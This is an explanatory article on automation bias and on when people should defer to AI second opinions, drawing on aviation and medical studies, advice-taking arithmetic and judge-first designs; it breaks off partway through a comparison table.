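# Designing AI second opinions that do not produce wholesale deference

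## Second opinions and automation bias

An AI second opinion is an AI system's judgment on a question that a person is also deciding, and its purpose is to catch mistakes. A program may read the same X-ray as a radiologist, warn a doctor about a prescription, or comment on a lawyer's draft before it goes out. Research on how people respond to automated advice goes back to studies of aircraft cockpits in the 1990s.

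PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital medication error that shows how a second opinion can go wrong. A handwritten entry in a nurse's medication record called for Dilantin, a drug against seizures. The display on the automated dispensing cabinet, a locked machine that holds drugs for nurses to take, showed diltiazem, a heart drug, because someone in the pharmacy had accepted diltiazem as the correct drug in the ordering system. The nurse noticed the mismatch and trusted the display over the handwriting, though the cabinet was not designed to give opinions and was only repeating the pharmacy's mistake.

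A checker is an AI system that comments on a judgment a person has made or is about to make, while leaving the decision to the person. Under wholesale deference, the person adopts the checker's answer regardless of its merits, so their own judgment no longer affects the result. The checker then stops working as a check, and the two together are exactly as accurate as the checker alone.

Checkers differ in how much they leave for the person to do. An adviser recommends a course of action. For example, ScriptSwitch, a prescribing tool for British family doctors described in Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis on over-reliance, displays a recommended prescription when it finds a match, and the doctor clicks "Accept", "Edit Original" or "Prescribe Original". A second reader produces its own answer from the same material the person uses, as when software prints a diagnosis on a heart trace that a physician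 is about to interpret. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models as advisers on infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10 percent of cases, patients received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

An alarm sounds only when it detects something. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied computer-assisted cancer detection, count the output of such alerting tools as non-binding advice, though the person also has to decide how to interpret the absence of an alarm. A language-model assistant that reviews a draft is closest to what Goddard calls a critiquing system, which takes the physician's proposed plan and the patient's data and returns a critique of the plan. One language model can fill several of these roles in a single conversation,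 depending on what the user asks.

### The cockpit experiments

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. A person who acts on wrong automated advice makes a commission error, as the nurse did in trusting the cabinet. A person who misses a problem because the automation did not flag it makes an omission error, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared. Complacency is a narrower idea, meaning reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research center, links automation bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

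Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and their colleagues elicited both errors in flight simulator experiments. In one, professional pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters programmed the crew alerting screen to display a false engine fire message. While preparing the pilots, they had reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, according to the trade publication Aviation Today. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

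So the pilots knew the right rule and broke it. A written exam on the limits of cockpit automation would have identified almost none of them. When they explained their decisions, pilots also tended to recall signs of fire that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. The researchers called this phantom memory. Asking people whether they checked the evidence is therefore a poor way to find out, even if they answer in good faith.

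The experimenters also made some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and it may only show that careful pilots feel accountable.

If everyone in an experiment has the automation, the experiment cannot show that the automation causes their errors, because they may simply be inattentive. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center compared people with and without the automation in a study published in 1999. The fullest account of the design is in Skitka's *Automation*, the final report on a research agreement with NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick continuously to keep a moving target centered on the screen. They also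 watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events in all.

Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended how to respond. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or map contradicted.

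The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same events, or 3 percent. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but a mean of 2.44 misses works out to 59 percent.) The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or about 65 percent. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

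The aid still helped overall, despite the error rates. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figures for the twelve events on which the aid failed were calculated by subtraction from Skitka's totals.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
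| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students gained about eleven correct responses from the aid and lost about six, for a net gain of five. A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, and the aided students scored 88.67. They did not defer wholesale, since they got about five events wrong that the aid got right and caught a little under half of its failures. But their own judgment added almost nothing to their score. A student who followed the aid's correct prompts and was as vigilant as the unaided group on the other twelve events would have scored close to 100.

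Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66), although these correlations are based on 39 people. Overestimating the aid does not explain the errors, because the students guessed that it announced 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent.

The experiment's design limits how far its results generalize. The students had infallible instruments on the same screen, so they were always wrong when they followed the aid against the gauges. A physician reading an ambiguous scan has no such reference, which makes it harder for an observer to tell when the physician should have resisted the advice.

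### Crews, training and attention

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes, and a second person seems a natural remedy for automation bias. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested this remedy and two others, instructions and an on-screen prompt, with 144 students. Of these, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot shared the monitoring and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. One third of the crews were told that they could verify the aid's directives, and another third that they must. The last third were also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every directive.

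Pairs made as many commission and omission errors as people flying alone. The on-screen prompt had no effect. Commission errors averaged 3.84 out of six after the ordinary training and 3.31 after training that taught people they must verify, a difference too small to count as an effect. Only the explicit lesson about automation bias reduced commission errors, to an average of 2.59. No intervention reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

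A likely reason for the split is that a commission error starts with a directive on the screen, which can remind trained students of the warning. In an omission error, nothing happens on the screen to remind them.

The modest success with students did not carry over to professionals. Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, tested professional crews in simulated flights and found no effect of either the bias training or the prompts to verify. Crews were no less prone to automation bias than solo pilots, and the phantom memory of the engine fire persisted even with a colleague in the next seat. Pilots' performance on a control flight and the importance of the event best predicted how they did. The professionals' results should count for more than the students' in predicting what a warning about over-reliance will do in a real workplace, because the students had first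 used the equipment that same day.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed an explanation based on attention. Earlier researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones draw attention away from the automated one. Automation bias, in their view, depends on similar shifts of attention and is more than a faulty rule of thumb for weighing evidence. The strength of either effect depends on the person, the situation and the automation together.

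They concluded that complacency affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". The attention account helps explain why. Each time the system works, the person who looked away has lost nothing and has done better on their other tasks, so practice with a reliable system mostly teaches people not to watch it.

Looking at the evidence is not always enough either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of drug-safety alerts, cites earlier findings of people who opened information that was sufficient to show the automation was wrong, but didn't take it in and made automation errors anyway. The nurse at the cabinet did take in the discrepancy but gave it too little weight. Skitka had similarly distinguished people who act before seeking other evidence from people who notice the evidence but discount it. A prompt to verify can help only the first group,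 which may partly explain why the prompts did so little.

Parasuraman and Manzey made the stronger claim that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in individuals or in teams. The evidence supports them if "prevent" means eliminate, but not if it means that training is useless. The explicit lesson cut the students' commission errors by about a third, and Goddard's thesis cites a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which training reduced the failure to verify. By contrast, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists training, prompts and even deliberate exposure to automation failures among countermeasures with little success. According to the same paper, highly accurate automation raises the rate of automation bias. Users of a more accurate checker can therefore be expected to catch a smaller share of its mistakes, though it will make fewer of them.

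### From the cockpit to the clinic

Medicine borrowed the concept of automation bias from aviation. In a 2012 systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt screened 13,821 papers and kept 74, from health care and several other fields. Their pooled result for clinical decision support, software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment, was that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26 percent, according to the summary in *Automation bias* (2026) by the Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care. This increase is relative, so if clinicians would have erred in 30 of 100 cases on their own, wrong advice would bring that to about 38. *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019), from Patient Safety Solutions, reports that in the same body of work, clinicians dropped their own correct decisions in favor of wrong advice between 6 and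 11 percent of the time.

These figures describe software from before language models, such as programs that check prescriptions against fixed rules, and they average over very different tasks. The effect still occurs with newer systems and can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which deliberately wrong suggestions sharply lowered the accuracy of 27 mammogram readers at every level of experience. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial that found automation bias in physicians who used a language model for diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* also suggests that fluent, confident prose may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but identifies no study that tested this directly.

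In most of the research that Goddard and her co-authors reviewed, people performed better overall with decision support, as Skitka's students did. In prescribing, where the evidence is strongest, Goddard's thesis cites a review which found that computerized dosing advice reduced the risk of a toxic dose by more than half. Heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure made automation bias worse. The systematic review lists things that reduced it, including training, emphasizing the user's accountability, the position of advice on the screen, regularly updated confidence levels, and giving information instead of a recommendation. The first two fit poorly with the cockpit studies, where neither training nor imposed accountability changed what professional pilots did. The others are part of the checker's design and do not depend on people remembering to be careful.

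People can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). Under-reliance is common enough to matter. Goddard's thesis describes experiments in which people who had watched an automated aid make mistakes went on to distrust even reliable aids. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious can therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees or gives. It may lead people to drift towards the checker's answer if they see it first, or to reject good advice if they have already settled on their own answer. Goddard's thesis cites a 2003 study by Berner and colleagues in which physicians stayed strongly anchored to the diagnosis they had made before consulting the software. Earlier work by Teich and colleagues had found physicians more receptive to advice that did not require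 changing their initial plans, although such advice is the least able to correct a mistake.

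## When following the AI is right and when it is a mistake

A doctor who follows a program's wrong advice has made an error but not necessarily a bad decision. If the program is right nine times in ten and nothing in the case suggested that it was wrong this time, following it was reasonable. To judge whether people rely on AI too much, we need a standard for how much they should.

Trust is the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the act of adopting its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of them with novices, and noted that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Reliance is appropriate when the person can tell whether each piece of advice is right and accepts or rejects it accordingly. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good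 results, but Raees and Papangelis regard this as mere compliance.

Wholesale deference is by definition not appropriate reliance. It could still be the best policy available to a particular person, and the case for it has grown stronger as AI has improved.

### The argument for deference

If the AI is more accurate than the person on a given kind of case, and the person cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, then the person should always take the AI's answer on those cases. Overriding it now and then would, on average, replace better answers with worse ones, because the person could not pick out the cases where an override would help.

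There is now good evidence from medicine for the claim about accuracy. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in Science on April 30, is a study from Harvard, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and other institutions. It tested OpenAI's o1 model on 76 emergency cases from Beth Israel, in Boston. The model and two attending physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of the patient's visit. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the model, and when asked to guess, they nearly always said they could not tell. The table gives the share of cases in which the model and each of the first two physicians identified the correct diagnosis or a very close one.

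| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The gap was widest at triage, where the least information was available. OpenAI had replaced o1 with newer models before the study appeared, so the gap is probably wider today. In October 2026, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* reported that a Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual and confusing cases.

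An AI that outperforms unaided doctors would not by itself justify deference if doctors using it did better still, but often they don't. For comparison, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced earlier results on six diagnostic cases, where the median score was 92 percent for GPT-4 alone, 76 percent for physicians with access to GPT-4, and 74 percent for physicians with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials in which doctors working with a language model did not clearly beat the model working alone. In the latest of these, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion first or second, but still did not clearly outperform the AI. In August 2026, Medical Economics took it for granted that physicians will eventually make AI's results worse, in an article headlined *When will human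 physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*

### The arithmetic of taking advice

A short formula shows how much a person must be able to tell about the advice before their own judgment is worth keeping. Suppose that a task has two possible answers, that the person alone is right with probability pH, and that the AI is right with probability pAI. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with. When the AI disagrees, the person adopts its answer at rate H if the AI is right and at rate F if it is wrong. Then:

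accuracy with advice = pH·pAI + pH(1−pAI)(1−F) + (1−pH)pAI·H

The first term covers cases that the person and the AI both get right. The middle term covers cases where the person is right, the AI is wrong, and the person holds firm. The last term covers cases where the person is wrong, the AI is right, and the person switches. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) present the formula in *Beyond AI advice* and found average values of 0.34 for H and 0.20 for F across ten datasets.

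Take a person who is right 75 percent of the time and an AI that is right 85 percent of the time.

| Response to conflicting advice | H | F | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows all of it | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Average rates in Berger and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A good judge of advice | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| A perfect judge of advice | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

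A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong adopts both at the same rate, so H equals F. With these numbers, their accuracy is 0.75 plus a tenth of that rate, so it rises from 0.75 if they follow none of the advice to 0.85 if they follow all of it. If accuracy is all that matters, the argument for deference is correct given its premises.

The good judge in the table beats the AI by five points, though, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that people cannot tell right advice from wrong. If F stays at 0.20, H has to exceed about 0.58 for the person's judgment to beat deferring to the AI. The people in the ten datasets fell well short of that. They did discriminate, since they took right advice more often than wrong, but they rejected so much right advice that they would have done better in this example by following the AI blindly.

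Physicians in a more recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), came closer. When the 46 physicians had been wrong, they adopted the model's correct advice 64.3 percent of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 64.6 percent of the time, so F was about 0.35. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In the example above, their rates would give an accuracy of 0.847, almost exactly the same as blind deference, so weighing the advice would have made almost no difference overall.

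The person also needs a higher H to add anything as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time and F is still 0.20, H would have to be about 0.87.

Assuming independent errors probably makes the results look too good, because a blurred scan is hard for both the person and the AI. Suppose both are wrong on the same 10 percent of cases, instead of the roughly 4 percent that independence implies, while each keeps the same overall accuracy. The good judge's score falls from 0.90 to 0.86, and even a perfect judge reaches only 0.90. Real diagnoses also have more than two possible answers, so a doctor can switch from one wrong answer to another.

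### More accurate at what, and for whom

The first premise is about how the AI compares with one person on one kind of case, which published averages may not show. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, praised the Science study but objected to a press release claiming that the AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to list diagnoses as a second opinion, whereas emergency doctors mostly decide who needs care first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge.

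Accuracy figures also give the same weight to a wrong diagnosis that leads to an extra blood test and one that leads to the patient's death. Brodeur and colleagues used a set of training cases to measure what share of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared in the model's list. The median was 92 percent, which was not significantly better than the physicians' result. The study therefore offers less support for deferring to the model where errors matter most.

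The AI can also be strong at one stage of a task and weak at another. Mass General Brigham described a test of 21 language models on 29 published cases. The models were good at reaching a final diagnosis, but all of them failed more than 80 percent of the time to produce an appropriate list of alternatives. Newer models may well do better. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model whose advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, was high-quality overall but poor in complex cases. Such a weakness is a reason to override the AI only if the person does better in those cases, and doctors struggle with them too, choosing the best treatment only 47.1 percent of the time without advice.

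People may be able to tell when they know less about a case. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found that nine primary care physicians followed the AI in 30.2 percent of cases from their own field and 60.4 percent of specialist cases. Deferring more where one knows less is sensible, and it doesn't require spotting errors in the advice.

Often the person also has information that the AI lacks. The language models in the Science study worked from text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can hear how distressed the patient is. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the value of such information directly. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both, and sometimes with neither.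 The AI never had access to the histories. Giving radiologists the history improved their diagnoses. This advantage is not permanent, since a hospital could supply the same history to a language model.

A vendor's update can suddenly change when a doctor should follow the AI, because a model that is better on average can still do worse on some cases. On 70 difficult published cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, outperformed the older GPT-4 on 17 and did worse on five. A doctor who had learned when to rely on GPT-4 would have had to relearn some of that for the new model, without knowing which parts had changed.

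### What one decision at a time leaves out

Even if deferring to the AI is the best policy for each decision, it causes other problems when a whole profession does it. One is that everyone who uses the same model makes the same errors. If two doctors who are each right 75 percent of the time judge independently, both will be wrong in about 6 percent of cases, so a patient who sees both has a fair chance that one of them will notice the problem. If both follow the same AI, which is right 85 percent of the time, each doctor becomes more accurate, but they are wrong together in 15 percent of cases, and a second appointment no longer helps catch the error.

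The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses such as health care, and courts can hold a doctor, but not a program, responsible. Accountability is therefore a reason to keep a person in charge, but it does not show that overriding the AI makes patients safer. A doctor who overrules a more accurate system and harms someone also bears some responsibility. If the doctor simply signs whatever the system recommends, this meets the oversight requirement in form only, and any real oversight comes from the people who chose the system and monitor its results.

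Wholesale deference can also erode the skill people need to notice when the AI fails. The person's own accuracy, pH, drops out of the formula, so it could fall from 0.75 to 0.60 over several years without changing the results. If an update then lowered the AI's accuracy to 0.70, people who had kept their skill would do better alone, but they would first have to notice the change. People who no longer form their own judgments have nothing to compare the AI with. How quickly this skill fades is an empirical question, but the risk counts against deference wherever no one else is checking the AI's results.

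### Whether outcomes teach people to spot bad advice

One hopeful reply to the argument is that people who use a checker for long enough see how its advice turns out, and should learn when to ignore it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

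Physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer for both groups was 50. They rated it 69.5 for patients with the high label and 51 for those with the low label. They had seen a fair amount of evidence against the label. At these treatment rates, a typical physician treated about 17 patients with the low label and saw about 12 recover, the same proportion as among patients with the high label.

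In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, since 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, though the correct rating was zero for both.

Following advice also affects what evidence a person sees. In the first experiment, physicians left only about three of the 30 patients with the high label untreated, so they had few untreated patients to compare with the treated ones. Physicians who gave more doses to patients with the low label tended to rate the drug as more effective for those patients (a correlation of 0.40). Neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability significantly predicted how often they gave the drug, which is another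 sign that people's trust in an AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians' behavior may have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated, and doctors learn to respect established classifications. This is a fair defense of the decisions to treat, but a weaker one of the effectiveness ratings, which asked the physicians to judge what they had just seen. Real practice could help, because doctors know more about real diseases. But real outcomes arrive later, are often seen by a different doctor, and have many more possible explanations, so experience alone seems a poor way to learn when to distrust the AI.

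People can sometimes tell good advice from bad, however. In one experiment included in *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026), seven orthopedic specialists looked for fractures in 12 spinal X-rays with the help of a simulated AI that was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy rose by about nine points. If they had adopted right and wrong advice at the same rate, a weaker adviser should have made them less accurate. The sample is tiny, and part of the gain may have come from looking at each X-ray twice, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that experts cannot judge advice at all.

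### When people follow too little

Agarwal and colleagues studied radiologists who had predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78 percent of them, but on average the predictions did not improve their diagnoses. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reports a similarly small effect among radiologists, whose accuracy was 90.09 percent without AI and 90.61 percent with it.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. The AI's help improved diagnoses when its predictions were highly confident and made them worse when its predictions were uncertain. It also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these patterns and found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated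 its reading as independent of their own, when both rested largely on the same image.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60 percent, and the AI also says 60 percent. If disease and health were equally likely beforehand and the two readings were independent, together they would justify an estimate of about 69 percent. If both readings come from the same shadow, the right estimate is still close to 60. A radiologist who only gives the AI's reading too little weight would still do somewhat better with the AI than without it, but counting the same evidence twice can make the AI's help harmful.

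Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist without AI, depending on what the AI predicts. Under this arrangement, people defer to the AI only on selected cases. The argument for wholesale deference also assumes that the AI is more accurate than the person using it, but about a fifth of the radiologists were more accurate than the AI.

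Cabitza and colleagues found that under-reliance (disuse) was a larger problem than over-reliance (misuse) across six studies of more than 300 medical professionals reading scans, heart traces and endoscopy images. Each participant recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer only 28 percent of the time. Based on the pooled odds, they adopted roughly a third of the right advice and less than a fifth of the wrong advice, close to the averages from the ten datasets.

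Committing to an answer first may itself have encouraged people to keep it. Switching rates also varied widely between studies, from 13 percent among radiologists reading knee scans to 44 percent among the spine specialists. Cabitza and colleagues put appropriate reliance at 28 percent overall, but their scoring method understates it. When the participant and the AI were both right, the case counted as appropriate only if the participant's confidence went up, so a doctor who was certain from the start and stayed certain lowered the score.

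The problem persists with language models. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians whose initial diagnosis was wrong corrected it after seeing the AI's advice in only 35.4 to 47.2 percent of cases, depending on the physician. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the remaining cases.

### A case for deference by rule

Pilots must obey the automated Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) almost without exception. It tracks nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend if a collision is close. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend.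 The DHL crew obeyed TCAS and the Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

International guidance at the time was not clear enough about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if the controller says the opposite.

The strongest reason for requiring pilots to follow TCAS instructions is coordination. The TCAS units on two aircraft exchange messages and choose opposite maneuvers, so each instruction is safe only if the other crew follows its own. Even a pilot who is skilled at judging advice can cause a collision by going the other way.

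Following TCAS also makes sense because it does one narrow task using direct measurements of distance and altitude, while a controller works from radar that updates every few seconds and may not know what instruction the crew has received from TCAS. The crew has well under a minute to act and can seldom judge another aircraft's path reliably by eye, especially at night. Engineers can test the TCAS logic in huge numbers of simulated encounters before regulators approve it, and nobody changes it between flights. If the alarm is false, following it usually means only a small change in altitude. Warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground take priority over TCAS, but such exceptions are few and pilots learn them in advance.

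A diagnostic assistant may have the same advantage in accuracy, and an emergency room may involve some of the same time pressure. But one doctor's safety doesn't depend on another doctor obeying the program. Diagnosis is also open-ended, the patient can supply information that the program never received, and an unnecessary operation does far more harm than an unnecessary climb or descent of a few hundred feet. Vendors can also replace the model between patients. Checking a drug dose against a patient's weight and kidney function comes closer to meeting the conditions, because the question is narrow and the rules can stay fixed.

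Unlike a crew facing a TCAS alert, the pilots in Mosier's simulator could check the false fire message against other instruments, and no other aircraft was relying on them to obey it.

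## Who should judge first, the person or the AI

Two opinions are independent if neither has influenced the other. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before looking at the scan can no longer give an independent opinion, and neither can an AI that has read the doctor's diagnosis. Independent opinions can still share errors, for example when both are based on the same blurred scan. But if one opinion has shaped the other, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

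In commit-first order, the person records a judgment before seeing the AI's. The usual alternative is to show the AI's answer along with the case. The argument for committing first depends on three claims: seeing advice early narrows what a person looks for and considers, recording a judgment first helps people resist that influence, and they resist wrong advice more than right advice. The third claim has the weakest support, but commit-first order improves people's ability to tell good advice from bad only if that claim is true.

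### The pull of advice seen first

Mosier's pilots shut down an engine because of one message, without confirming it on the other instruments. A newer experiment suggests that advice also removes people's doubts. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment about 35 percent of the time without AI advice, but only 1 percent of the time with access to it. When money was at stake, the rates were 39 and 7 percent. The experiment did not track what people looked at, so it supports the claim about narrowing only indirectly.

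People who already have an opinion seem harder to sway. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced readers most when they appeared before the reviews, and much less when they appeared after. Readers who saw the reviews first had formed an impression from other people's opinions, which is a weaker commitment than recording their own.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet health company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60 percent or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

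Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91 percent of findings, compared with 89 percent for those who judged the X-ray first. The gap is small partly because most findings are absent from any given X-ray, which leaves little to disagree about. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who judged first.

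The influence of the AI's flags is clearer in findings close to the 60 percent threshold, because the AI was almost equally confident about those it flagged and those it didn't. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. Among radiologists who committed to an answer first, the figures were 25 and 40 percent. A flag seems to have had a much larger effect on people who had not yet answered. The effect was concentrated in less serious findings. For flagged findings that needed urgent care, the two groups' reporting rates were almost equal, at 67 and 65 percent.

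### Resistance to right and wrong advice

The radiologists who committed to a judgment before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which experts seldom disagree, where the correct answers are most reliable. When the AI was right about these findings, radiologists who committed first were 94 percent accurate and the others were 96 percent accurate. When it was wrong, the figures were 66 and 62 percent.

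Having radiologists commit to a judgment before they saw the AI's answer lowered their accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. This order would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than half as often as it was right, which means an AI accuracy below about 67 percent. The AI in this study was 94 percent accurate across all findings. Overall accuracy was 91 percent for the radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately and 90 percent for those who committed first, a difference too small to confirm in a study of 19 people.

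The best evidence for selective resistance comes from Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Yan randomly assigned 240 student teachers at a Chinese university to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, to see the recommendation first, or to work without AI. They chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. A panel of seven experts had agreed on the best answers. Six of the recommendations matched the panel's answers, and six contained a plausible mistake. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed assignments. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on students at random.

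With misleading advice, students who committed first chose both the right plan and the right reason 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the figures were nearly equal, at 65.2 and 66.2 percent. Taken at face value, these results mean that committing first improves accuracy unless the AI is right more than about 94 percent of the time. But the estimate for good advice is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes a loss of roughly 12 points from committing first, which would lower that threshold to about 57 percent. Half of the advice in the study was also wrong, far more than anyone would accept from a working checker.

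Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Eighty-six people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition, the AI's answer appeared with the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

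People who had committed were fairly good at judging these objections. They kept their answer 84 percent of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, and switched 59 percent of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. Yet their final accuracy of 93.2 percent was not significantly better than the 92.3 percent they achieved when the advice came with the photographs. In about a quarter of the cases that the AI got wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so no objection appeared. Kokje and colleagues found that people did better on the AI's errors when they committed first, but only after excluding these cases. That exclusion removes people's own initial mistakes from only the commit-first side of the comparison.

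The table compares people's final accuracy in the three studies. The figures for the face-matching study were calculated from its published error rates.

| Study | AI right: advice shown with case | AI right: person commits first | AI wrong: advice shown with case | AI wrong: person commits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, clearest findings | 96% | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Yan | 66.2% | 65.2% | 37.3% | 53.5% |
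| Kokje and colleagues | 94.0% | 95.7% | 71.7% | 62.4% |

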